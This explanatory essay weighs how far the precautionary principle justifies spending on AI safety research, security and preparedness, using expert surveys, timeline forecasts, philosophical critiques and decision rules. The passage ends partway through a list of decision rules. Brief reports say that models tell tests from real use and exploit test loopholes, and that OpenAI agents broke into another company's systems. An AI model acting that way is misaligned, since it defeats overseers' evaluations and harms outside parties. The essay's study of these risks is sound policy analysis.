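# Precaution and AI: How Much to Invest in Safety Research, Data Security and Preparedness When Harms Are Uncertain

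## What is uncertain about harm from AI, and what can be done in advance

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of work, including writing text and software, answering scientific questions, and carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable ones. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The report divides the dangers into malicious use (someone uses a model to attack a computer network or to help design a weapon), malfunctions (a system fails, or its operators lose control of it) and systemic effects, such as disruption of the labour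 market. Fraud with AI-generated content happens every day. The worst outcomes in the report have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past cases.

Governments and companies still have to decide, before the evidence is available, how much to spend on protection. The best-known answer to this problem is the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. Whether it is a good answer depends partly on the kind of uncertainty involved.

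### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *uncertainty*, where there is no record from which to estimate them. A motor insurer faces risk. It cannot tell which of its customers will crash next year, but it can estimate from millions of past policies roughly how many will, which is enough to set a premium. A firm that launches the first product of its kind faces uncertainty. It has no similar launches to count, so any probability of success it writes down is a judgement about a single case.

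Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the model that links actions to outcomes. For example, if a city is planning a reservoir for 2080 and some climate models show more rain while others show less, its engineers disagree about how the system works as well as about the odds. Catastrophe from AI looks much like a case of deep uncertainty. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that too little is known to give any estimate.

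Analysts usually advise governments by predicting what will happen and then recommending the policy that does best if the prediction is right. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty this practice can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions, because experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. He recommends that analysts use several models at once, look for policies that perform well across them, and revise as they learn.

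The uncertainty about AI catastrophe can be deep even though experts give probabilities for it. Those probabilities are personal judgments, whereas an insurer's crash rate is calculated from records of past crashes. The surveys show how much the two differ.

### How large the harm could be

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its newest round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was about 18%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. About half of respondents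 (51%) gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures have known weaknesses. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they do not reflect later developments in the field. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the group drew its sample. Nine in ten people did not reply, and it is hard to know whether worried researchers were more likely to answer. The question's wording seems to matter less than one might fear. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group randomly assigns variants of the question, one of which is limited to the next hundred years, and in 2023 every variant produced a median of 5% or 10%.

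A more recent but much smaller poll found broadly similar results. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the sample expected AI to be good for humanity overall. A researcher can hold both views, expecting a good outcome while still seeing a 10% chance of catastrophe.

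Extinction is only the most extreme harm AI might cause. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 have a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The financial threshold is much easier to reach. Hurricane Katrina exceeded it in 2005 with fewer than 2,000 deaths. A series of very expensive cyberattacks could therefore count as catastrophic, so the result is little evidence about the risk of extinction.

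The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), asked how important AI will have been by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, the rank of electricity, 24% to level 9, the rank of agriculture, and 11% to level 10, the rank of the rise of humans. Together, the top two levels imply about a one in three chance that AI will be at least as consequential as agriculture by 2040. These forecasts indicate how much is at stake, but the scale measures importance, whether good or bad, and 57.5% of these experts expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

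This spread is a serious problem for anyone setting a budget. If two people agree on everything else, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 25%, the second expects a loss 25 times as large, and no survey can show which of them is right.

### When it could come

When a catastrophe might happen is uncertain, as well as whether it will. Two people can agree that it has a 10% chance and still want quite different measures if one is thinking of 2028 and the other of 2060.

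Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible for AI progress up to 2030 and don't predict which will occur. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel looked further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters'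 median was 2047. Because the 2050 median applies only if AGI is agreed to exist before 2100, the experts' figures together imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026. Its medians for the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of that year were between three and four hours, and a model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

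The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast progress, gives much earlier dates, and its forecasts have also moved a good deal within a single year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the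 best human researchers without AI. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that such an AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks in METR's report, and that the published version also lacks some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz, who is very worried, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at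 somewhat under 50%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the fast forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones that AI completes at these companies are far shorter than the forecasts imply. Naam finds that the length of task AI could handle at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

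Some of the disagreement about dates comes from how the question is worded, not from different views of the world. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot clearly explain the 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions. Harm also need not coincide with any of these milestones. A criminal could do great damage with a model well short of AGI, and a superhuman AI researcher might arrive without causing any harm.

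### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

A measure can become outdated. Improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A law that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used in initial training would therefore miss more and more of what makes them capable, and by then companies and inspectors would have built their routines around it.

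Waiting for better evidence is risky because time alone may not produce it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Waiting is riskier still if the early forecasts are right. If the decisive events come in 2027, there is time for perhaps one more round of studies, rather than the decades available if they come in 2050.

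But the dilemma is more serious for some measures than for others, because entrenchment is mainly a danger with rules. A research grant that leads nowhere ends when the money runs out, and a company that has secured its models too tightly can relax its security.

### Four kinds of response

*Safety research* is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, testing them, and keeping them under human control. *Data security* protects model weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough for a thief to copy the model), training data, and the records and systems that AI can reach. *Preparedness* means having monitoring, plans, staff and reserves in place before an emergency. *Restricting development* means slowing, limiting or stopping work on more capable systems. The first three are spending on protection, and only the fourth holds back the technology itself, though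 public debate often treats all four as a single demand for "caution".

The comparison below is a judgement from how each response works, not a set of measured costs.

| Response | Main cost | Can one undo it? | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Salaries, computing power, and talent drawn from other work | Yes; the money is gone but the findings remain | Years, with no guarantee of a result |
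| Data security | Equipment, staff, and slower work inside the company | Mostly yes; a theft that it fails to stop is permanent | Months for basic measures, years for defence against states |
| Preparedness | A standing expense, even in years when nothing happens | Yes, though a disbanded team takes time to rebuild | Months for plans, longer for trained staff and reserves |
| Restricting development | Little public money, but benefits that come late or never | In law yes; the lost time does not come back | At once if one firm pauses; years if rival states must agree |

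Restriction varies most from case to case. OpenAI paused parts of its own development in 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems, and a firm can lift such a pause whenever it likes. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a much larger restriction, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. A delay on that scale would need other countries to cooperate, and the Trump administration objects that they won't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury remark: "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Even people who want the option of restriction do not think it is ready. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at leading AI companies asked for government support to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require. Those tools take money and time to develop, so keeping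 restriction available requires investment in advance.

Researchers agree far more on the need for safety research than on how fast AI should develop. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research, but 34% preferred faster development over the next five years, 29% the current speed and 34% slower development. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% favored slowing development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% favored a temporary halt. This greater support for slowing down may reflect a change in opinion after a year of incidents, or only a different and much smaller sample.

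The size and timing of the harm are both unknown, and different assumptions about them favour different spending. If the critical period is 2027, a doctoral programme in AI safety that opens this year will graduate nobody in time, whereas better security and a rehearsed emergency plan could still help. If it is 2050, researchers have decades to build on earlier work, and the emergency team has to be paid through many years without an emergency. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks for plans that can work in the time a 2027 arrival allows but will not collapse if nothing decisive happens that year. A columnist in The Irish Times wrote that "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency", and few of the people surveyed would disagree. But a finance minister or a company board still has to decide how much safety research, security and preparedness to buy now, and whether to pay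 for the means of restriction as well.

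## What the precautionary principle says, and whether it is coherent

The term "precautionary principle" covers several different principles. The mildest only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Others require governments to act, or require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. Critics usually attack the demanding versions and defenders often fall back on the mild ones, so a good deal of the dispute depends on which version each side means.

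### The main texts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that governments had often ignored early warnings of damage that timely action could have prevented. This was part of the reason people demanded such a principle.

The most influential wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a conference in June 1992. Governments agreed to apply a "precautionary approach" to the environment as far as they are able. If the damage might be serious or irreversible, they may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective protection. Under this wording, they can still delay a measure for other reasons, such as that it costs too much or would not work.

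In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens people's health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causal links. The participants added that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. This version drops the condition about cost and no longer requires the harm to be serious or irreversible. It does not specify the measures, but it calls on decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including "no action", which presumably means not going ahead with the activity.

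The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was meant as working guidance for officials. They may invoke the principle when they have identified a potentially harmful effect but still cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty after as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. The acceptable level of risk is then a political decision. Any measures should be proportional to society's chosen level of protection, treat like cases alike, and be consistent with existing measures for similar risks. A total ban may be the only possible response to some risks but disproportionate for others. Officials should compare the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as the science develops.

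The Commission's guidance lists funding a research programme among the actions the principle may inspire, so a government can apply the principle to AI without restricting anything. If it does impose restrictions, scientists must work to improve the data while those precautionary measures are in force, and the measures may last only as long as the data are inadequate and the risk seems too high.

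The Commission is more cautious than the Wingspread group about shifting the burden of proof to producers. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already have to show that their products are safe before selling them. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger of most other products, and authorities can shift the burden to the producer only case by case.

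### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all statements of the principle. A *damage condition* specifies which harms count. A *knowledge condition* specifies how much evidence must link the activity to the harm. A *remedy* specifies what to do when both conditions are met. A precautionary principle needs all three, but many advocates leave at least one unspecified.

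The Rio text is the standard example of the weak version, which has a demanding damage condition (serious or irreversible harm), a modest knowledge condition (something short of certainty) and hardly any remedy. It allows governments to act and bars them from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The strong version makes the remedy a duty, so governments must take precautions once the conditions hold. The burden-of-proof version instead changes the knowledge condition. The developer needs evidence of safety, so ignorance counts against the activity. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite an especially strict example from the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which nobody should go ahead with certain activities until people fully understand the harm they might do.

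The three parts can vary independently, so these versions do not fall on a single scale from lax to strict. A government could require very little evidence before it pays for a study and a great deal before it bans a product. That seems sensible, since a false alarm does little harm if it leads to a study and a lot if it leads to a ban. Someone can therefore be very cautious about AI, in the sense of acting on weak evidence, without wanting to restrict it.

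### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle would paralyse anyone who took it seriously.

1. Under the strong principle, a government must not take any course that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence for the harm is incomplete.
2. Every course might cause serious harm, including regulation and including doing nothing.
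3. The principle applies to all courses alike.
4. So the government must take none of them, and the principle forbids the very precaution that it was supposed to justify.

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) applies this to AI. A government that bans AI development might forgo AI-designed cures for humanity's worst diseases, but allowing it might lead to humanity's destruction.

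The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of precaution has to reject one. In practice, people often drop step 3 without noticing. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people focus on the dangers that are vivid to them, usually those of a new technology, and overlook the dangers of going without it.

The philosopher Rupert Read rejects step 2. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he argues that precaution means refusing to choose between two grave risks and looking for a safer third course. He would have farmers turn to organic and other older methods rather than choose between genetically modified crops and heavy use of pesticides. This is good advice where such a course exists, but nobody has shown that one exists for advanced AI.

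Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel, both philosophers, put something narrower in place of step 1. Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and confines it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which come from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
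- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- All the outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner's conditions for using maximin avoid some well-known counterexamples. Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that will most likely save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001% chance of a major safety problem that the trials missed. A regulator using maximin alone would reject the drug. Under Gardiner's conditions, the regulator would not use maximin, because experts have supplied a probability and thousands of lives are a gain worth caring about.

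Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) adds a two-part requirement of proportionality. *Consistency* means the version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also recommend against it. Officials check this by applying the same damage and knowledge conditions to the measure's side effects as to the original threat. *Efficiency* means they should prefer the less costly of the measures that pass this test.

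Suppose officials act only on catastrophes for which scientists can describe a credible mechanism. If scientists can describe how the technology could cause a catastrophe, but not how banning it could, the ban passes. If they can describe both, the ban fails, and officials have to find another measure or adopt a different standard of evidence. This removes the paralysis, because some measures pass and others do not. But the result now depends heavily on the standard of evidence, and two governments with different standards could consistently adopt opposite policies.

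Sunstein still supports precaution against some risks. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these he favours a large margin of safety, which regulators should achieve by the cheapest means. Druzin and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation cite his attack on the strong principle, although he accepts precaution for the kind of risk they want to leave unregulated.

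### Peterson's claim of incoherence

Martin Peterson, in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), made a more general claim. He listed conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet all of them when some outcomes are fatal. Somewhat simplified, three of the conditions conflict. Precaution requires that if two options could end in equally bad disasters, the rule prefers the one less likely to do so. Dominance requires that if one option is never worse than another and sometimes better, the rule ranks it higher. Trade-off requires that if one option has better prospects apart from disaster, some reduction in the other's risk of disaster would exactly make up for it.

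Suppose two policies, A and B, have the same chance of catastrophe, but B brings more prosperity if the catastrophe does not happen. B is then better by dominance. The trade-off condition says that some reduction in A's risk would make the two policies equally good. That reduction cannot be zero, because B is better when the risks are equal. But any reduction above zero, even one chance in a trillion, makes A strictly better by the precaution condition. So no reduction makes the policies equally good, which contradicts the trade-off condition.

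The theorem shows that a government that gave absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe would have to give up any amount of ordinary prosperity for the slightest reduction in risk. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that a defender can reject the trade-off condition, and that Peterson's precaution condition misstates what the principle means. The second point seems right about the actual texts. The Rio governments asked for cost-effective measures, and the Commission wants officials to weigh benefits and costs, so neither text gives every tiny reduction in risk priority over everything else. Peterson also proved a theorem against a weaker precaution condition, but the Rio wording only rules out a reason for delay and does not rank options, so a theorem about rankings cannot refute it.

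Peterson later suggested that precaution is better as a guide to belief than to action, because a false alarm is usually a less serious mistake than failing to notice a real danger. Precaution of this kind would affect how scientists advise a government but would not settle what the government should do with the advice.

### Which threats count

If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to trigger the principle, anyone could trigger it by describing a catastrophe. Philosophers call a related problem *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion people. The man thinks this is almost certainly false, but if he multiplies the number of deaths by the tiny probability that the threat is real, he may conclude that he should pay. If the result is too small to justify paying, the stranger can name a larger number.

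The problem also affects people who reject the precautionary principle and calculate expected losses instead. Phillips-Robins takes an example from the judge Richard Posner. Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that would crush the Earth into a very dense sphere. Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of human extinction is $600 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of a strangelet is equivalent to a certain loss of $600 million.

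Manson showed that the mere possibility of catastrophe cannot be enough to justify a precaution, because any remedy might conceivably cause a catastrophe too. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since a person who worships one god to be safe may offend another. A principle with such a low threshold leads to the paralysis Sunstein described.

Ignoring all small probabilities is not a satisfactory solution either. Phillips-Robins compares saving one life for certain with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives. The second is clearly better. If each further step reduces the probability by the same proportion and enormously raises the number of lives, each new option still looks better than the last. After about 460,000 steps the chance of success is below 1%, and more steps can bring it close to zero. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step was not an improvement, and none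 seems to fit that description.

Phillips-Robins finds a partial answer in Bayesian statistics, which combines a new estimate with prior beliefs. Suppose past experience suggests that programmes of some type have effects of around zero, give or take 10 lives, and that a claim to save *x* lives has a typical error of *x*. The standard formula then puts the expected benefit at 100*x*/(100 + *x*²) lives. A claim to save 10 lives has an expected benefit of 5, while a claim to save 1,000 has an expected benefit of only about 0.1. Above 10 lives, the larger the claim, the smaller the expected benefit. This result depends on the assumptions, which suit a field with a long record of modest results. There is no such record for the effects of advanced AI.

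A usable threshold should exclude fantasies without excluding real dangers that science has yet to prove. Read's example of a fantasy is a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth. Climate change was already a real danger in 1991, although the scientific consensus was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

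The Commission's threshold handles both. No scientific evaluation gives grounds for concern about the Pumpkin. On climate, officials in 1991 could have relied on credible scientists even if they had been a minority, because the Commission wants officials to consider minority views from reputable researchers. The strangelet is a harder case, but the threshold would at least have led to a study before a ban. Loss of control of AI meets the threshold fairly easily, since the AI Impacts survey found that worry about such outcomes is not a fringe view among researchers. The threshold works less well for a danger so new that no reputable group has studied it.

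Read doubts that any formula can separate credible threats from mad ones, and he trusts ordinary judgement to do it. Judgement is surely enough for the Pumpkin, but it is least reliable in disputed cases such as AI. Read worries less than some about a "robot apocalypse" because he expects industrial society either to be deliberately scaled down or to collapse before AI could become that powerful. Many AI researchers would disagree, and a minister could not use his approach to decide between them.

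One could also set a numerical threshold. Phillips-Robins objects that the threshold would have to vary by hazard. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not be. Officials need probabilities to set these thresholds, and if they have probabilities they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

It is much easier to put a lower limit on a probability than to estimate it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% agree that it is above 0.1%. If the threshold for precaution is 0.1%, they also agree that it has been passed, however much they disagree about the expected loss. And if the chance is anywhere near 1%, AI is a poor example of Pascal's mugging, which requires a probability so low that nobody would normally act on it.

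### A halt, unrestricted development or funded research

Suppose a government fears that developers could permanently lose control of a very capable AI system. It has three options: halt work on more capable systems, leave development unrestricted and spend nothing on protection, or let development continue while paying for safety research. The versions of the principle support different options.

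| Version | Halt | Unrestricted development | Development with funded safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Permitted if cost-effective | Uncertainty is no excuse for it | Permitted if cost-effective, and uncertainty is no reason to wait |
| European Commission | Only if milder measures protect too little | Hard to defend | Supported as a proportionate first step |
| Strong, with the measures left open | One way to comply | Ruled out | Another way to comply |
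| Burden of proof | Follows until developers show that their systems are safe | Ruled out | Not enough by itself |
| Ban on anything that might be catastrophic | Ruled out if halting could also end badly | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Maximin under Gardiner's conditions | Favoured if it removes the worst outcome | No worse than funded research | No better than unrestricted development |
| Steel's proportionality | Depends on the dangers of the halt itself | Ruled out if the threat meets the standard of evidence | Likely to pass |
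| Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle | Only if nothing cheaper gives enough safety | Ruled out | Supported if it adds safety cheaply |

Maximin compares only worst outcomes, so it surprisingly ranks doing safety research and not doing it equally. The research may make loss of control much less likely, but it cannot make it impossible, so the worst outcome is the same either way. Phillips-Robins raises the same objection about pandemics, where no available policy eliminates the worst case. A halt might eliminate it for AI if every country took part, but that would put Gardiner's second condition in doubt, because many people care a great deal about the medical and economic gains that a halt would postpone.

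Whether a halt to AI development passes Steel's consistency test depends on its design. If one country stopped alone, a less careful developer elsewhere might build the dangerous system first, which is itself a credible route to catastrophe. The halt could then fail by the same standard that ruled out unrestricted development. A halt that all the leading countries observed would avoid that problem. Safety research is easier to defend, but some techniques for keeping models under control also make them more useful, and so may speed up development. That possibility would be enough to rule out the research under a rule that forbids every conceivable catastrophe, whereas Steel's test would require evidence that the effect is large enough to be catastrophic.

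The efficiency test also favours research, which costs far less than a halt. But it can settle the choice only if research would provide the protection the government wants. If the government foresees that dangerous systems will arrive before the research produces results, it has a precautionary reason to restrict development as well.

A government can consistently pay for safety research on precautionary grounds and decline to order a halt to AI development. The weak principle, the Commission's guidance and Sunstein's principle all allow that combination, and so does Steel's test if a halt would be dangerous or needlessly expensive. The burden-of-proof version does not, because no developer can at present prove that a much more capable system would be harmless, and demanding proof would in effect order a halt. Safety research would still matter under that version because it would be the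 only way for developers ever to meet the demand.

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of its existential risk, so states are not free to choose among these versions of the principle.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that is not confined to the environment, because it appears in treaties on climate, biodiversity and the sea, and governments have extended it to public health. They also argue that it imposes a duty. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must exercise due diligence even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal applied similar reasoning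 to greenhouse gases. Since many experts warn of an existential threat from AI, Druzin and colleagues conclude that the conditions for the duty are met.

The other half of the argument rests on the right to life. It also has a practical advantage, because human rights bodies can hear complaints where other international courts might lack jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats that never materialise. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. Human rights treaties do not bind AI companies directly, but they require states to protect people from harm those companies cause.

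Druzin and colleagues themselves cite much of the considerable authority on the other side. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The WTO's Appellate Body had earlier noted that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still had no authoritative formulation. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. In policing cases, the European Court of Human Rights has used the much narrower test of whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The Human Rights Committee did consider harm from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead in a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, but it found no breach of the right to life.

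No court has applied any of this to existential risk from AI, so the duty is at best an extension of existing law. Its content is also unclear, because Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. States would at least have to assess the risks, supervise the activity and cooperate with one another, but they could arguably do all that without halting it. Druzin and colleagues also think that governments should not let AI products onto the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". This is the strictest form of the burden-of-proof version, and they concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support.

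The weaker reading of the law, that the principle merely permits precaution, may be of more immediate use. A government that restricts a dangerous AI product could still invoke the principle when another country challenges the restriction as a barrier to trade. The WTO's Appellate Body has accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a minority of qualified scientists when they set health policy.

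### The case for cost-benefit analysis instead

Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle because he considers it unjustified in theory and too vague in practice. He also thinks cost-benefit analysis is too well established in Washington to replace. His essay proposes amending Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on how American agencies should evaluate regulations, so that agencies apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks.

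Phillips-Robins's theoretical argument is that deep uncertainty makes no sense for people who have to act. Commuters may claim they cannot put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they take the train, which they would not do unless they thought the probability negligible. A policymaker who does nothing about a risk has also made a bet. Since probabilities guide the decision anyway, he argues, it is better to state them and try to improve them.

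But a choice reveals only a range for the probability behind it. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. If it weighs only the expected loss, it must think the chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. Its refusal doesn't show whether its estimate is one in 20,000 or one in a billion, or give any reason to trust that estimate. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that a political scientist could be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on it. Phillips-Robins replies that flawed estimates call for better ones. That is reasonable where better ones are possible, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check estimates against.

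His practical objection is harder to answer. A policymaker who fears a pandemic and consults the precautionary principle learns little more than that she should do something. She still has to decide which precautions to take and how much to spend on each. Likewise, none of the versions above yields a budget for AI safety research, and the weak ones explicitly rely on a judgement about cost.

However, when the result of an analysis depends on a very small probability of an enormous loss, Phillips-Robins wants agencies to make a convincing case in words as well as numbers. In practice this brings him close to the weak principle, because both let an agency fund protection before the science is settled but require it to consider the cost. He and defenders of precaution still disagree about whether the agency must first put a probability on the catastrophe. Phillips-Robins thinks it has no real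 alternative, while defenders of precaution believe it can choose sensibly without one.

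## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing when there is no single agreed probability. These rules often lead to different decisions, so a government's choice of rule can matter as much as its beliefs about AI.

Suppose a government can spend nothing on protection (safety research, security and preparedness together), invest in it, or halt work on more capable AI. AI might then cause only mild disruption, severe harm that comes late, or severe harm that comes early. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome would be, all things considered.

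| | Mild disruption | Severe and late | Severe and early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 100 | 20 | −100 |
| Investment in protection | 98 | 70 | 0 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Investment lowers the score by 2 points and brings no benefit if the disruption is mild. It helps a lot against late harm, because researchers have time to find something useful, but early harm still does great damage. The halt scores 40 in every state because it prevents the severe harm but also gives up most of the benefits of AI.

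### Expected utility with a range of probabilities

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the option's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that one of the two severe states occurs, and suppose the two are equally likely. The severe payoffs then average −40 with no spending and 35 with investment. No spending has an expected utility of 100 − 140*p*, investment has 98 − 63*p*, and the halt has 40.

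Investing is better than spending nothing once *p* passes 2/77, or about 2.6%, and better than the halt until *p* reaches about 92%. Someone who puts *p* at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both invest.

Disagreement matters more when the estimates fall on both sides of 2.6%. No spending is better by about 1.2 points if *p* is 1%, while investment is better by about 17 points if *p* is 25%. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome advised making a best guess at the probabilities and maximising expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2020) describes the main worry about this, which is that a policy that is best under the government's guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.

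One can instead keep the whole range. Philosophers picture it as a committee, each member of which is sure of a different probability. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss five rules for turning the members' views into a decision. With a committee whose members hold every value of *p* from 1% to 25%, the rules give these results:

- **Liberal** permits any option that at least one member ranks first. The government may invest or spend nothing.
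- **Maximal** permits any option unless all the members agree that some other option is better. The result here is the same.
- **Conservative** permits only an option that every member ranks first. There isn't one, so the government may do nothing on the list.
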